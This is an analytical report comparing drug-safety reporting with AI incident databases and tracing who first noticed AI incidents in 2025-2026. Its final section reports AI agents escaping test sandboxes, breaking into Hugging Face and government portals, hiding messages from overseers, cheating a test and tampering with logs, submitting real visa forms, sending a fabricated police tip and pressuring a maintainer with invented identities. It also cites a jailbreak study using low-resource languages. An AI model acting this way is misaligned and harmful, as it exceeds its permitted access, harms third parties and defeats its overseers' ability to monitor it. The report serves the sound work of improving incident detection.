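Doctors around the world use ivermectin against parasites. In people who carry very large numbers of *Loa loa*, a worm found in Central and West Africa, the drug can cause encephalopathy, a dangerous brain disorder, so a clinic in Ohio could prescribe it for decades without seeing a case. *Serious adverse reactions associated with ivermectin* compared VigiBase reports from sub-Saharan Africa with those from elsewhere, and its results fit the known risk of encephalopathy in Africa. The comparison was possible because African health workers had reported cases.

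For a long time, there were few reports on malaria drugs to compare. Health programmes distributed an estimated 240 million courses of artemisinin combinations, then the new standard treatment, between 2004 and 2008, but VigiBase, WHO's database of drug reaction reports, held only 60 reports on them by the end of 2008, according to *Assessment of global reporting of adverse drug reactions for anti-malarials*. Most reports on malaria drugs came from rich countries or countries without malaria. Some poorer countries had collected several hundred reports of drug reactions but could not submit them to WHO. Menang and colleagues note that, more recently, Eritrea published a warning about involuntary movements in children and young adults who took one artemisinin combination, and Uganda published one about high blood sugar in patients on the HIV drug dolutegravir.

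Contaminated medicines are a harder test, because the maker may be the last to admit a problem. In July 2022 doctors in the Gambia noticed an unusual number of young children with kidney failure, and about 70 children died. The country had no laboratory that could test the cough and cold syrups the children had taken. Laboratories abroad found two toxic solvents, diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, in four syrups from an Indian manufacturer, which denied responsibility. WHO issued a worldwide alert on 5 October.

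Indonesia was then struggling to explain its own rise in childhood kidney failure. After the alert, officials there tested for the same poisons and found them in syrups from other makers. More than 200 Indonesian children died, and an earlier alert might have saved some of them. The warning helped even though the products were different, because it told Indonesian doctors what to look for. An AI warning could similarly prompt one developer to test its model for an error found in another's.

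Doctors in the Gambia, one of Africa's smallest countries, were the first to see the problem with the syrups, and borrowed laboratories and WHO did most of the remaining work. The first warning did not come from a company report, and the US rule could not have required one because the syrups had no US licence. The case supports Iradukunda's view that everyone has an interest in what African clinics notice.

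### Which regulators can act, and which rely on others

WHO grades medicines regulators from maturity level 1 to 4, and level 3 means a stable, well-functioning system. At the end of 2025, 62 of its 194 member states had regulators that had reached level 3 or were on its lists of more advanced authorities. Some of the other 132 may have better regulators than this suggests, since WHO had supported assessments in only 98 countries. The WHO Regional Office for Africa (2025) counted seven regulators at level 3 in its region, up from two in 2018. In August 2026, Mozambique became the tenth country on the continent to reach level 3, a count that includes Egypt, according to WHO's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection* (2026).

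Collecting reports is the easier part of pharmacovigilance. Menang and colleagues surveyed 50 specialists in 34 low- and middle-income countries. All said their countries had working procedures for collecting reports, but only 54% said they had procedures for detecting signals and 28% for weighing a drug's risks against its benefits. Half didn't know what proportion of reports had been analysed. Most regulatory action on safety copied richer countries' decisions. The researchers selected the specialists, who were mainly African, so the percentages may not hold for poorer countries in general, but they suggest that many reports go unread.

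Copying can work well when a regulator does it deliberately. In WHO's collaborative procedure, national regulators receive another body's detailed assessment of a medicine and then make their own decision. Sixty-nine regulators take part in the version based on WHO's assessments, and 68 take part in a similar version based on trusted regulators' assessments. Zambia used this kind of reliance to approve lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV, in 12 working days. In WHO's pilots, reliance also cut the approval time for most changes to medicines already on sale from several years to less than six months. AI developers have an advantage over drug makers here because they can generally correct a model without waiting for each country's approval.

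Relying on foreign regulators works less well for harms that appear after approval. Zambia can reuse a laboratory's findings about what is in a tablet, but a foreign safety decision depends on which patients' reactions were reported. *The Burden of Adverse Drug Reactions in Africa* found that Africa supplied only 1.02% of reports on 54 medicines for which genes can affect how patients respond. An African regulator that adopts a foreign decision on one of these drugs may be relying mostly on evidence from people with different genes.

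### What a developer's duty would cover

A similar duty would require AI developers to report harm to regulators in other countries once somebody local had noticed it. If the nurse in the fever-syrup example told the developer, the company would have 15 days to tell the major regulators, without waiting for proof that the chatbot was to blame. The duty would also settle whether developers must report harm that happens abroad, which EU law on AI leaves unclear. But it could not replace those regulators, because they would still have to read the report, compare it with reports from other companies and decide what to do.

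An AI developer that holds its chatbot's conversations can count how many parents asked about a dose, whereas a drug company doesn't see its customers take their pills. The developer could then estimate how often the chatbot's answer was wrong instead of relying on a ratio between reports. Lawmakers could therefore require developers to search for dangerous answers as well as pass on complaints.

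The word "unexpected" would be hard to apply to chatbots. Drug labels list known reactions, so a regulator can check whether deafness, for example, was expected. Chatbots often come with a general warning that they make mistakes, so a developer might argue that every wrong answer was expected. A workable rule would need something closer to a drug label, such as a list of known errors by subject and language.

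The nurse could also use the existing drug safety system, because VigiBase accepts reports of medication errors. Their share of its reports from the Americas has risen from 1.3% to 5% since 2015, perhaps because staff have become better at classifying them. A cluster of overdoses from one region might well attract attention. But the standard information in a report identifies the syrup and not the chatbot, so investigators would probably start with the label on the bottle or the spoon in the box. They would look at the chatbot only if the report included where the mother got the dose.

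## What AI incident databases see and miss

People who want to know how often AI causes harm have to use public databases, which mostly contain what newspapers, courts or regulators have already published. AI has no equivalent of VigiBase, the WHO's database of suspected drug side effects, where a nurse's report can be recorded even if no journalist hears of it.

### How four databases work

Anyone can submit a source, such as a news article or a court filing, to the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. An editor decides whether the source describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the rules. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a credible near miss, and at least one source that supports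 the essential facts. To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

The fever-syrup overdose would pass the first four tests but fail the last until somebody made it public. A social media post by the mother might be enough, because when there is no better evidence, editors accept first-hand posts that they can preserve or corroborate. If a pharmacist had stopped her at the counter, the event would probably count as a near miss. If a lecturer had found the spoon error by testing the chatbot before anyone relied on it, the error would usually count only as an "issue", a separate category for hazards that have not yet led to an event.

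According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor finds events through Event Registry, a news platform that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models label each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Another model uses three articles from different outlets to summarise the event and record the country and type of harm. The OECD doesn't independently verify the stories.

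In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,660 entries, about 2,000 more than in mid-September. The AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1,828 in mid-November. Part of this tenfold difference comes from the OECD's broad category of hazards, which its models apply very loosely. Entries recently classed as hazards include a warning from the head of MI6, Tesla's plans for self-driving cars, and a $10 million fund that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance set up to protect encryption. Two almost identical entries cover the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. The monitor also recorded an incident when bank staff in Taiwan stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a scammer, although the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm.

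Other errors come from weak sources or misreading. In July the OECD monitor classed a story about layoffs as an incident, even though its entry labelled the information unverified and anonymous. The OECD entry *U.S. Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Model Disrupt South Korea's Cybersecurity Collaboration* misspells the model's name as "Mitos", presumably for "Mythos". The monitor also adds articles to an event for only four days, after which new coverage is likely to become a separate entry. This limit works for a car crash but works badly for a welfare scandal that reporters uncover over a year.

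AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has a wider scope and includes disputes that other databases might reject, such as a complaint that Adobe trained an image generator on competitors' pictures. It began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. Anyone can submit a case, which a reviewer then checks. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, counted 905 AIAAIC entries in May 2024, compared with 657 in the AI Incident Database. They found that the two shared only six data fields, so merging the databases would be difficult.

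MIT's tracker uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports by cause, type and severity, and collects no incidents of its own. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) estimated from spot checks that the models' severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a later pilot that compared eight models with two human reviewers on ten incidents. The reviewers often disagreed with each other, and their agreement on severity scored only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models met this low standard, agreeing with the reviewers' final verdict on severity at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. When assigning risk levels under the EU's AI Act, four models did worse than chance. Better instructions brought the best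 model up to the human level, but the researchers had developed those instructions on the same ten incidents.

| Database | Input | What qualifies | Languages | Latest known size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions and editors' searches | A specific event with harm or near harm | Several, but mostly English sources | About 1,800 |
| OECD monitor | Automated news feed | Actual or plausible harm | Apparently many | About 19,660, including hazards |
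| AIAAIC | Public submissions | Incidents and controversies, including simple algorithms | Unclear | 905 in May 2024 |
| MIT tracker | AI Incident Database | As its source | As its source | As its source |

### Where the reports come from

Iradukunda calculated that African countries supplied about 1.3% of the OECD monitor's incidents between February 2020 and July 2026, and about 4.2% of the AI Incident Database's. Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, roughly 18% of the world's population. Per person, the rest of the world has about 17 times as many entries in the OECD monitor as Africa does, and about five times as many in the AI Incident Database. Both databases cover the same continent, so the threefold difference between Africa's two shares must come from how each database collects and classifies events. One likely reason is that the AI Incident Database's editors search African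 news sites and fact-checking services.

These comparisons do not show how often AI harms Africans, because the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms reported

Population is a crude measure of exposure, since many people rarely use AI. Africa's share of AI use would be a natural alternative, but no reliable estimate seems to exist. The table shows how much the choice of measure matters. A value of 1 would mean that Africa has as many reports relative to exposure as the rest of the world.

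| Africa's assumed share of exposure | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| 18% (its share of population) | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 5% (invented) | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 2% (invented) | 0.65 | 2.1 |

If Africa had only 2% of the world's AI use, it would be over-represented in the AI Incident Database. But AI use is a poor measure of exposure, because AI systems can harm people who never use them. A bank's software can refuse a loan to a farmer who doesn't own a phone, and Iradukunda notes that attackers outside Africa can use AI against African targets. Even a perfect measure of exposure would not reveal the harm rate or the share of harms reported.

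Figures for other regions are incomplete. Agarwal and Nene found that India, which has about as many people as Africa, accounted for 2.3% of AIAAIC's entries in May 2024, while the United States accounted for 46.9%. No comparable figure seems to exist for Latin America.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. Their titles give a rough idea of which countries the database covers. Among the first 122, seven clearly concern India, three concern African countries (Egypt, Ghana and South Africa) and one concerns Latin America, a case from a Brazilian labour court. Fifteen concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people.

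Atherton, an editor, noticed reports of fake election videos in Kosovo, searched the local media and worked backwards through older coverage. This search gave the small country more entries than India, Africa and Latin America combined, although it had no exceptional wave of AI harm. Atherton rightly warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. But they show that local outlets may have reported many incidents that nobody has yet added to a database.

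The AI Incident Database has drawn on a narrow range of sources from the start. Its *Initial Collection Methodology* reports that a research assistant assembled much of the first collection from the top three pages of Google results. By May 2024 the most common sources were the *Guardian*, the *Verge* and the *New York Times*, and four named people had submitted about half of all incidents. Recent entries draw on a Slovenian medical association and a Japanese city's website, so the range is growing.

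Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be over-represented. It would be better to measure this bias by checking which incidents in an independent record also appear in the database. Nobody appears to have done this for different languages, but researchers have done something similar for self-driving cars.

### Reading incidents as epidemiologists would

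In 2026 Abraham and colleagues proposed treating incident counts as health agencies treat early case counts in an epidemic, as an incomplete signal that experts have to interpret. The experts would place each type of harm in one of six phases:

1. No known occurrence.
2. Rare occurrence.
3. Rapid expansion, without effective controls.
4. Persistently common, without effective controls.
5. Common but controlled.
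6. Rare and controlled.

Each phase would suggest a response, from simple monitoring in early phases to compulsory reporting and audits in later ones. Analysts would correct the counts for late reports, growing exposure and bursts of media attention before deciding which phase applies.

Self-driving cars offer a good way to check what incident databases miss because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never recorded more than four incidents a month. The two counts were also only weakly correlated (0.12), so the database did not reliably show when collisions rose or fell.

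Abraham and colleagues then assigned a phase to each month, once from each source. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. A standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.06

A value of 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The comparison slightly disadvantages the database, because its figures included Tesla crashes and some incidents outside California. But even in a rich, English-speaking state with heavily publicised companies, media reports revealed almost nothing about how the official record was changing, so they are unlikely to be more informative about chatbot incidents in Malawi.

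The mileage data matter because a growing fleet can have more crashes while becoming safer. If a fleet drives four times as many miles and has twice as many crashes, its crash rate per mile has halved. In the AI Incident Database, monthly incidents stayed roughly flat while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, though the fall was not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues next asked whether informed people could do better than the statistics without using California's data. They removed the Tesla cases, because a human was supposed to supervise those cars, and read the remaining reports. They picked out three events: Waymo's first incident in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022, and the 2023 incident that took Cruise off the market. Two of these lined up with the most important shifts in the official record. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because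 the same team had also analysed that record. The method also depended on knowing who was operating which cars and where. Low-capacity states often lack this kind of knowledge about their own AI systems.

Deepfakes are a harder case because no authority counts how many are made. In place of a count, Abraham and colleagues used the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that programmers had given eight deepfake projects on GitHub, a software site. They used Google searches to adjust for media attention. Across 296 incidents, the adjusted figures showed a lasting rise that began in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The date held up when they changed their statistical settings.

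The result shows roughly when deepfakes became a persistent problem in the database, but GitHub stars do not measure how many Ghanaians received a fake video of their president. Exposure to the fever-syrup fault is easier to measure, because the chatbot's own records would show it. The final label also depended on judgement. Although the six-phase rules classed deepfakes as common but controlled, Abraham and colleagues chose "without effective controls" because nobody had shown that any intervention reduced the risk at a structural level.

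### Harms without a news story

The entries from May to July 2026 fit Iradukunda's point that deepfakes and scams are easier to discover than harms inside institutions. Atherton counted 27 entries on scams and impersonation and 25 on political influence, but only eight on decisions and surveillance by public bodies and other institutions, and five on jobs, pricing and profiling. The eight include two wrongful arrests in the United States and a mass ban of users by the chat service Discord.

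The rules for inclusion widen the gap. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat a statistical disparity as an issue, not an incident, unless somebody can identify the events behind it. If a university showed that welfare software rejects speakers of one language twice as often as everyone else, the finding would stay out of the incident collection until somebody traced actual decisions. A database of events needs such a rule, but evidence about unfair software often comes as a statistic. The OECD's monitor is less strict and has logged estimated losses from AI-enabled fraud across all of Brazil as one incident.

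Harm from clinical errors is hard to distinguish from the effects of illness. The AI Incident Database includes the case of a patient who had a stroke during a sinus operation in May 2023, allegedly in part because of an AI-enabled navigation system, but the case was added three years later. If a chatbot mistranslates a prescription in a rural clinic, the patient may fail to recover without anyone having a reason to contact a reporter.

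Slow harms may have no single day on which a newspaper would report an incident. Orembo gives the example of a digital identity programme that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse. People may lose access to services over several years. She argues that civil society groups often encounter such harms long before they appear in formal reporting systems, because these groups work directly with the people affected.

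News coverage also changes with editors' interests. The OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes and finds that some are receiving a smaller share of coverage over time. A theme's share could fall because the harm became rarer or because editors lost interest, and a database built from news cannot show which.

### National databases and local monitors

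An official database could collect cases that never reach the news. India plans to build one, an idea the National Bureau of Asian Research (2025) traces to an earlier report on AI guidelines. New Kerala's *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026) describes a January white paper from the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, under which the database would monitor safety failures and security breaches nationwide. India does not appear to have launched it yet.

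The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the government body where Agarwal works, has drafted a reporting standard. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* says that the standard will start with telecoms and digital infrastructure and that India hopes to promote it through the ITU. Starting there makes sense for a telecoms agency, but it leaves welfare offices and clinics until later. The planned database carries no penalties, so a ministry whose software wrongly cut off payments would lose little by not reporting it.

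In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a presentation to the NIST workshop, Turri (2026) proposes a compulsory government repository with powers to investigate, anonymous reporting for engineers, and public registers of AI systems that record their purpose and who is responsible for them. A register might be the most useful of these for a low-capacity state, because people can use it to see where to look before anyone has complained. A campaign group that knew which welfare offices used software could interview the applicants those offices had refused. A register could also help researchers estimate exposure.

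Africa has more proposals for monitoring AI incidents than working monitors. Iradukunda wants funders to support local researchers, journalists and civil society groups, and wants governments to monitor incidents nationally. Their findings could then go to the international network of AI institutes or, under bilateral agreements, to individual institutes and the EU's AI Office. Orembo says that Kenya's Communications Authority has set up a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for supervising new AI applications. The sandbox may produce some incident reports, though mainly about the products that enter it.

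The global databases have limited means to fill the gap. In January 2026, staff of the AI Incident Database wrote that it needed funding to sustain it, and they announced a one-year trial partnership with AI safety and compliance organisations. The partners will get direct input into how the database develops. If their customers are mostly companies in rich countries, they may have little interest in paying for searches of the Malawian press.

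### What better reading could add

A harm enters a news-based database only if somebody publishes a report of it and an editor or program finds and classifies that report correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 deepfake scams and 1,000 wrongful welfare refusals a year. Local media report 200 of the scams and five of the refusals, and the database picks up a fifth of what they publish.

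| Situation (all numbers invented) | Scams recorded | Refusals recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 | 1 |
| The database finds every published case, in every language | 200 | 5 |
| Local investigators bring 200 refusals to light; the database reads as it does now | 40 | 40 |
| Both improvements | 200 | 200 |

Perfect reading would increase both numbers fivefold but leave their proportions just as lopsided, so someone who looked only at the database would still conclude that the country's AI problem was deepfakes.

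Those four extra refusals could still help people learn what went wrong, and automated reading costs much less than training investigators. The Kosovo search suggests that a good deal of published material has not yet been collected. Searching more languages and sources would probably help most with scams, fake political videos and other harms that local reporters already cover.

Automated news reading is least reliable where it would be most useful. A model that confuses two spoon measures in a parent's question about a dose may also misread a newspaper's account of the resulting overdose. The article would also have to mention AI to be picked up, because Event Registry passes on only events with an AI-related tag. In many small languages, the main news source is local radio, which a text-based monitor would miss unless the broadcasts were transcribed.

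For credit, welfare and clinical harms, the extra money would do more good if it paid local people to interview applicants and patients. A few dozen interviews at one welfare office could reveal refusals that no newspaper has reported. The databases would still help compare those cases with similar ones abroad.

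## Who noticed the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 first

News-based databases rarely record who first saw an incident or how long that person took to understand it. For several incidents of 2025 and 2026, developers, victims and governments have published this information, in one case with times to the minute. These accounts help test whether better national monitoring would have produced an earlier warning.

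### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, with some safeguards off, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The agents got out and looked for the answers to the test. By 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. It uses language models to sort its security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with flagging the intrusion. The company shut the intruder out, reported the break-in to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July. It could tell from more than 17,000 recorded events that AI agents had carried out the break-in, but not whose model they were using.

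The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert on OpenAI's network prompted an investigation, and a day later OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had found one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation. OpenAI made its part public on 21 July.

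So the victim raised the alarm, and the company with the fullest records took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in. It had seen earlier signs too, as the technical report from OpenAI makes clear:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or software noticed | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled July's alerts did not know how much this mattered |
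| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network | Traced the activity to the hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken over a shared service, which had crashed | Took the service offline, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal accounts | Stopped the tests and, the next day, made the link to Hugging Face |

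OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. Its staff saw them but treated them as a familiar problem, a security flaw that they could patch, much as health workers mistook some Ebola cases for malaria. Counting from late May, OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to understand what its agents were doing, although it had the records and people with the skills to read them.

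Two staff members of the evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board. The report adds that the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked for days to make the scoring system accept it. They also tried to tamper with logs, which makes early warning harder because developers rely on logs to find out what their agents have done.

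METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. But the investigators had agreed to a narrow scope. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they looked only at 26 June to 13 July and did not assess how well OpenAI had detected or handled the problem. The dates before Hugging Face's announcement therefore rest largely on OpenAI's own account.

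Neither company credits a government with helping to identify the agents. The EU's AI Office learned of the break-in from OpenAI, and California's officials concluded that it fell below their reporting threshold. More monitoring in Malawi or Indonesia would have made no difference, and American monitoring does not seem to have made any.

### Three agencies that did not notice

Other agents left traces in government systems. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The delay that followed is the best documented of the year because documents about it were tabled in the Australian parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out in order.

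| Stage | Date | Days since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI has documented the breach by this date | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
| The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute know | 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing what it described as billions of past test and training runs. It emailed an inbox for public tips at 2.42 am, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. Services Australia's security team then took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

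Australia learned of the breach from the developer, 83 days late, even though it is a rich country with an AI institute and the agency concerned has a round-the-clock security centre. OpenAI has since apologised and, Fischer and Presta report, admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

The US State Department had a similar experience. An Anthropic model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government visa form. According to Hoefer, when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted it. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the model did this once in May and 19 times in August. Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. The department had processed none of them.

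A third case came to light at the same time. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model sent them a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model presented itself as someone who might know about the case. Anthropic detected the incident in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay.

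Both agencies had the evidence in their files. But an incomplete visa application from an AI model looks like one from a person who gave up halfway, and police often receive false tips from people. An AI specialist at either agency would probably have noticed nothing odd. If AI agents had been made to identify themselves, as GovAI's proposal for better attribution might require, an ordinary clerk could have spotted them.

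In another case, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, where few people were likely to notice an intruder, and used it to pass messages to each other. The public learned of OpenAI's involvement from Reuters in September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI has reported the incident to the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report.

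In July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned against drawing conclusions from other developers' silence. The warning was sensible, since Meta and Google have since disclosed similar events. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and the public learned of it nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked Google for comment.

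### What the British institute found in its own tests

Britain provides the clearest case of government monitoring that worked. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported nineteen events, in ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Most came from an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and a couple from one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Scientific American. In the worst case, which was more severe than the institute had expected, the Mythos agent researched the maintainers of an open-source software project, invented identities and pressed one of the maintainers to approve malicious code.

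The design of the tests contributed to these events. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had lowered the models' safeguards and deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The institute also hadn't told the models to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute's researchers were unsure whether the agent always understood that it was dealing with the real world. The events are therefore a poor guide to how often a released model would do such things, but they are good evidence that a public body can find dangerous behaviour if it gets access to the model and reviews what the model did.

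The finding also led Anthropic to examine the British case along with three others, which it had disclosed on 30 July after reviewing more than 141,000 records from cybersecurity testing (Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026)). It identified two recurring faults. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic also agreed to an outside investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, compared with METR's six days at OpenAI.

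Britain got this result although neither company is based there. It had the companies' cooperation and staff able to use it, which most countries lack. A state with little monitoring capacity could not easily copy the institute, but it could ask to receive the findings.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* depends almost as heavily on what companies choose to disclose. It includes cheating that METR found in its evaluations, two cases that companies shared anonymously, and 24 cases from public documents. Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with its models) supplied 21 of those 24, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three. Ranking developers by this count would suggest that Anthropic's agents misbehave most, but the company may just publish the most about them.

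### Grok's images, which anybody could see

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, to undress people in photographs, including children. Grok posted the resulting sexual deepfakes in public replies, so the people pictured, other users and researchers noticed them within days, without needing an investigation.

Governments reacted very differently. On 2 January 2026 India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to explain what it would do. On 10 January Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia followed the next day. The Philippines also blocked it briefly. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January under its law on online platforms. The Commission's investigation was still open at the end of August, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces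 tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

Indonesia could move quickly because its communications ministry had spent years ordering internet providers to block pornography and gambling. The ministry already had the legal power and the contacts, and it didn't need to know how Grok worked. The EU has far more AI expertise, but an investigation that may end in a large fine needs much stronger evidence than a temporary block does, because that evidence has to hold up in court.

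It is harder to say how much the block achieved. X had restricted image requests to paying subscribers on 9 January, a day before Indonesia acted. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. By then several governments, including California's, were putting pressure on X, so the change cannot be attributed to Indonesia alone. Indonesia restored access conditionally on 1 February, after X promised further safeguards. During the block, people could get round it with a virtual private network, and images Grok had already made kept circulating.

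Local monitoring mattered very little for noticing this harm, because the images were posted publicly on a global platform. It mattered more for helping the victims. A schoolgirl in Surabaya whose classmates are sharing a fake picture of her needs a teacher, police officer or helpline that will take her seriously, which a change in X's settings does not provide.

### Boko Haram and the languages that safeguards cover badly

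Boko Haram's use of six commercial chatbots, which investigators reported in July 2026, is the opposite case because nearly all of it happened in private. Each developer could have seen at most the activity on its own service. A question about drone batteries on one service might look harmless until someone connected it with a question about explosives on another, which required knowing who was asking.

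Without a date for the group's first use of the chatbots, nobody can calculate how long the warning took. It is also unclear whether any state's monitoring contributed. Even so, this case fits Iradukunda's argument better than the others here.

Developers catch some misuse from their own records. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a hacking group, which it judged to be working for the Chinese state, was using Claude to attack about thirty organisations around the world. It closed the group's accounts, warned the organisations it could identify and published a report in November. Anthropic detected the attackers partly by the volume and type of their requests. An armed group that asks a few questions a week is harder to detect, especially if it asks in a language that the developer's monitors handle badly.

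The best-known measurement of that weakness is now three years old. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, machine-translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little training data. GPT-4 gave harmful help with about 1% of the requests in English, compared with 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. For 79% of the requests, it gave harmful help in response to at least one of the four translations.

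That last figure is worth comparing with what chance would produce. If a request's success in one language had nothing to do with its success in another, the share that worked in at least one would be

1 − (0.47 × 0.57 × 0.71 × 0.84) ≈ 0.84

If the same requests had succeeded in every language, the share would have been only 53%, the figure for Zulu alone. The real result is much closer to the first case, so the requests that succeeded largely differed among the four languages. A tester who had fixed every failure in Zulu would have learned little about Guarani, and a developer that tests one African language cannot assume that it has covered the others.

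Newer evidence suggests a smaller but persistent problem. The international network of AI institutes tested two open models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Malay, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, though results varied by language and type of harm. The AI models that graded the answers were also less reliable in some languages than in others, so automatic monitoring may miss harmful answers in the same languages where safeguards fail. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, which understand small languages much better. That could help them recognise dangerous requests, but it could also make their answers to those requests more useful.

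### Where each signal appears

Sorting the cases by who could see them gives this picture:

| Where the signal appeared | Case | Delay | Did a state's monitoring help to find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's records | Medicare portal | Up to 54 days to find, 83 to tell Australia | No |
| Developer's records | Visa forms | One to five months to find | No |
| Developer's records | False police tip | About ten weeks to find | No |
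| Evaluator's tests | The British institute's nineteen events | Not public | Yes |
| Victim's systems | Hugging Face | A few days to find, nine to trace to OpenAI | No |
| Platform | Grok's images | Days | No, though states acted on it |
| Journalists | German wiki | About four months to reach the public | None known |
| Outside investigators | Boko Haram | Unknown | Unclear |
| Nobody | A model running on private hardware | Until somebody sees the harm | – |

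The last row has no case because an incident can be listed only if someone notices it. If Boko Haram ran an open model on a laptop, the first sign might be an attack, and even then investigators might not learn that the group had used AI unless they captured the laptop.

The table includes only events that somebody noticed and made public, so it probably makes every kind of observer look better at noticing incidents than it is.

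Many people who write about frontier AI expect early warning of loss of control to come from a few developers and the states that host them, and warning of misuse and social harm to come from people where the harm occurs. The cases support the first expectation fairly well. Two of the world's best-equipped governments had AI agents in their systems and learned of it from the developers. Even if every country in Africa had matched Australia's monitoring capacity, the world would still have waited for OpenAI to search its records. In these cases, more capacity in low-capacity states would have done almost nothing to warn the world sooner, whatever its other benefits.

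But the host states did not provide the warning either, as American officials mostly received it. The useful early signals came from developers, a British institute and a victim that happened to be an AI company with good security software. "A few developers and those they gave access to" describes these sources more accurately than "developers and host states". A host state could change that by requiring access, as the proposals for independent investigation would.

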